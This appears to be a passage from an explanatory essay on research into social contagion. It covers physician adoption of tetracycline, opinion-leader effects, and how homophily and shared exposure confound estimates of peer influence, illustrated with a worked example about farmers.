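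Van den Bulte and Lilien also acknowledge that their model treats adoption as a single step, which could hide the influence of colleagues if advertising made physicians aware of the drug and colleagues then persuaded them. The physicians' own accounts are consistent with this. Of the 87 adopters with data, 52% named a salesman as their first source of information and 10% named a colleague. As their final source before adopting, 5% named a salesman and 28% named a colleague, and no source was named more often than colleagues.

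Iyengar et al. (2011), in *Opinion Leadership and Social Contagion in New Product Diffusion*, still found influence in the adoption of another new product after controlling for marketing. Its strength depended on how much of the product earlier adopters used and on whether the people they influenced saw themselves as opinion leaders, so earlier adopters did not all have equal influence here as well.

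Even a clear effect in the tetracycline data would not be evidence for majority rule. In these models, a rise from 10% to 20% in the share of colleagues using the drug raises the odds of adoption by the same factor as a rise from 45% to 55%. Under majority rule, only the second rise would affect adoption. The models also follow each physician only until the first prescription, so they cannot show how current users respond to a tie among their colleagues or whether they switch back.

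### When friends are alike from the start

Advertising was a cause researchers could measure once they had thought of it. Homophily, the tendency of similar people to form links, is a harder problem. Shalizi and Thomas (2010), in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, start with a question parents ask, "If your friend Joey jumped off a bridge, would you jump too?" A boy called Ian might jump because Joey inspired him. They might also both jump because they like thrills, the same taste that made them friends through a shared love of roller coasters, or because the bridge is collapsing.

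Preventing Joey from jumping would make Ian less likely to jump only if Joey influences him. Records of who jumped, and when, may look the same whether or not Joey influences Ian.

Knowing that a friend acted first does not show that the friend had any influence. Suppose half of all farmers are experimenters, who have a 50% chance of trying a new method in any given year, while the others have a 10% chance. Friends are always of the same type, and nobody influences anybody. If your friend tried a new method last year, you are both probably experimenters, so your chance of trying one this year is 43%, compared with 24% if your friend tried nothing. The gap remains among farmers who tried nothing last year themselves, for whom the figures are 39% and 19%. Someone who could not see the farmers' types might easily mistake this gap for influence.

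Shalizi and Thomas prove that this problem is general. If a hidden trait affects both who becomes friends and how people behave, researchers can't tell from data on links and behaviour alone how much influence there is, even with a large data set, unless they make strong assumptions about how the process works. Shalizi and Thomas discuss a 2009 study by Sinan Aral and colleagues, which compared users of an instant messaging service who were alike on 46 characteristics. The effect of any trait missing from the 46 could still have been mistaken for influence.

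Nicholas Christakis and James Fowler had proposed a way around the problem, using friendships that only one person acknowledges. If Ian names Joey as a friend but Joey doesn't name Ian, influence should run mainly from Joey to Ian, whereas a shared trait might seem to work equally in both directions. Shalizi and Thomas simulated a network with no influence, and the two directions still differed. This can happen when people named as friends differ systematically from the people who name them.

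Friends also tend to be exposed to the same conditions, such as the droughts in Iowa or Lederle's mailings. *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) treats this as a second source of error, beside homophily. Researchers could correct for both sources of error if they measured every relevant trait and condition, but the paper notes that they rarely have such detailed data.

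The experimenters in Pennsylvania, India and Mexico avoided homophily by assigning positions in the network at random, so neighbours were no more alike than any other two subjects. But subjects therefore did not choose their neighbours, as people choose their friends. In India and Mexico, subjects did not even know who their neighbours were, so those experiments could not measure how far people conform to avoid a friend's disapproval.
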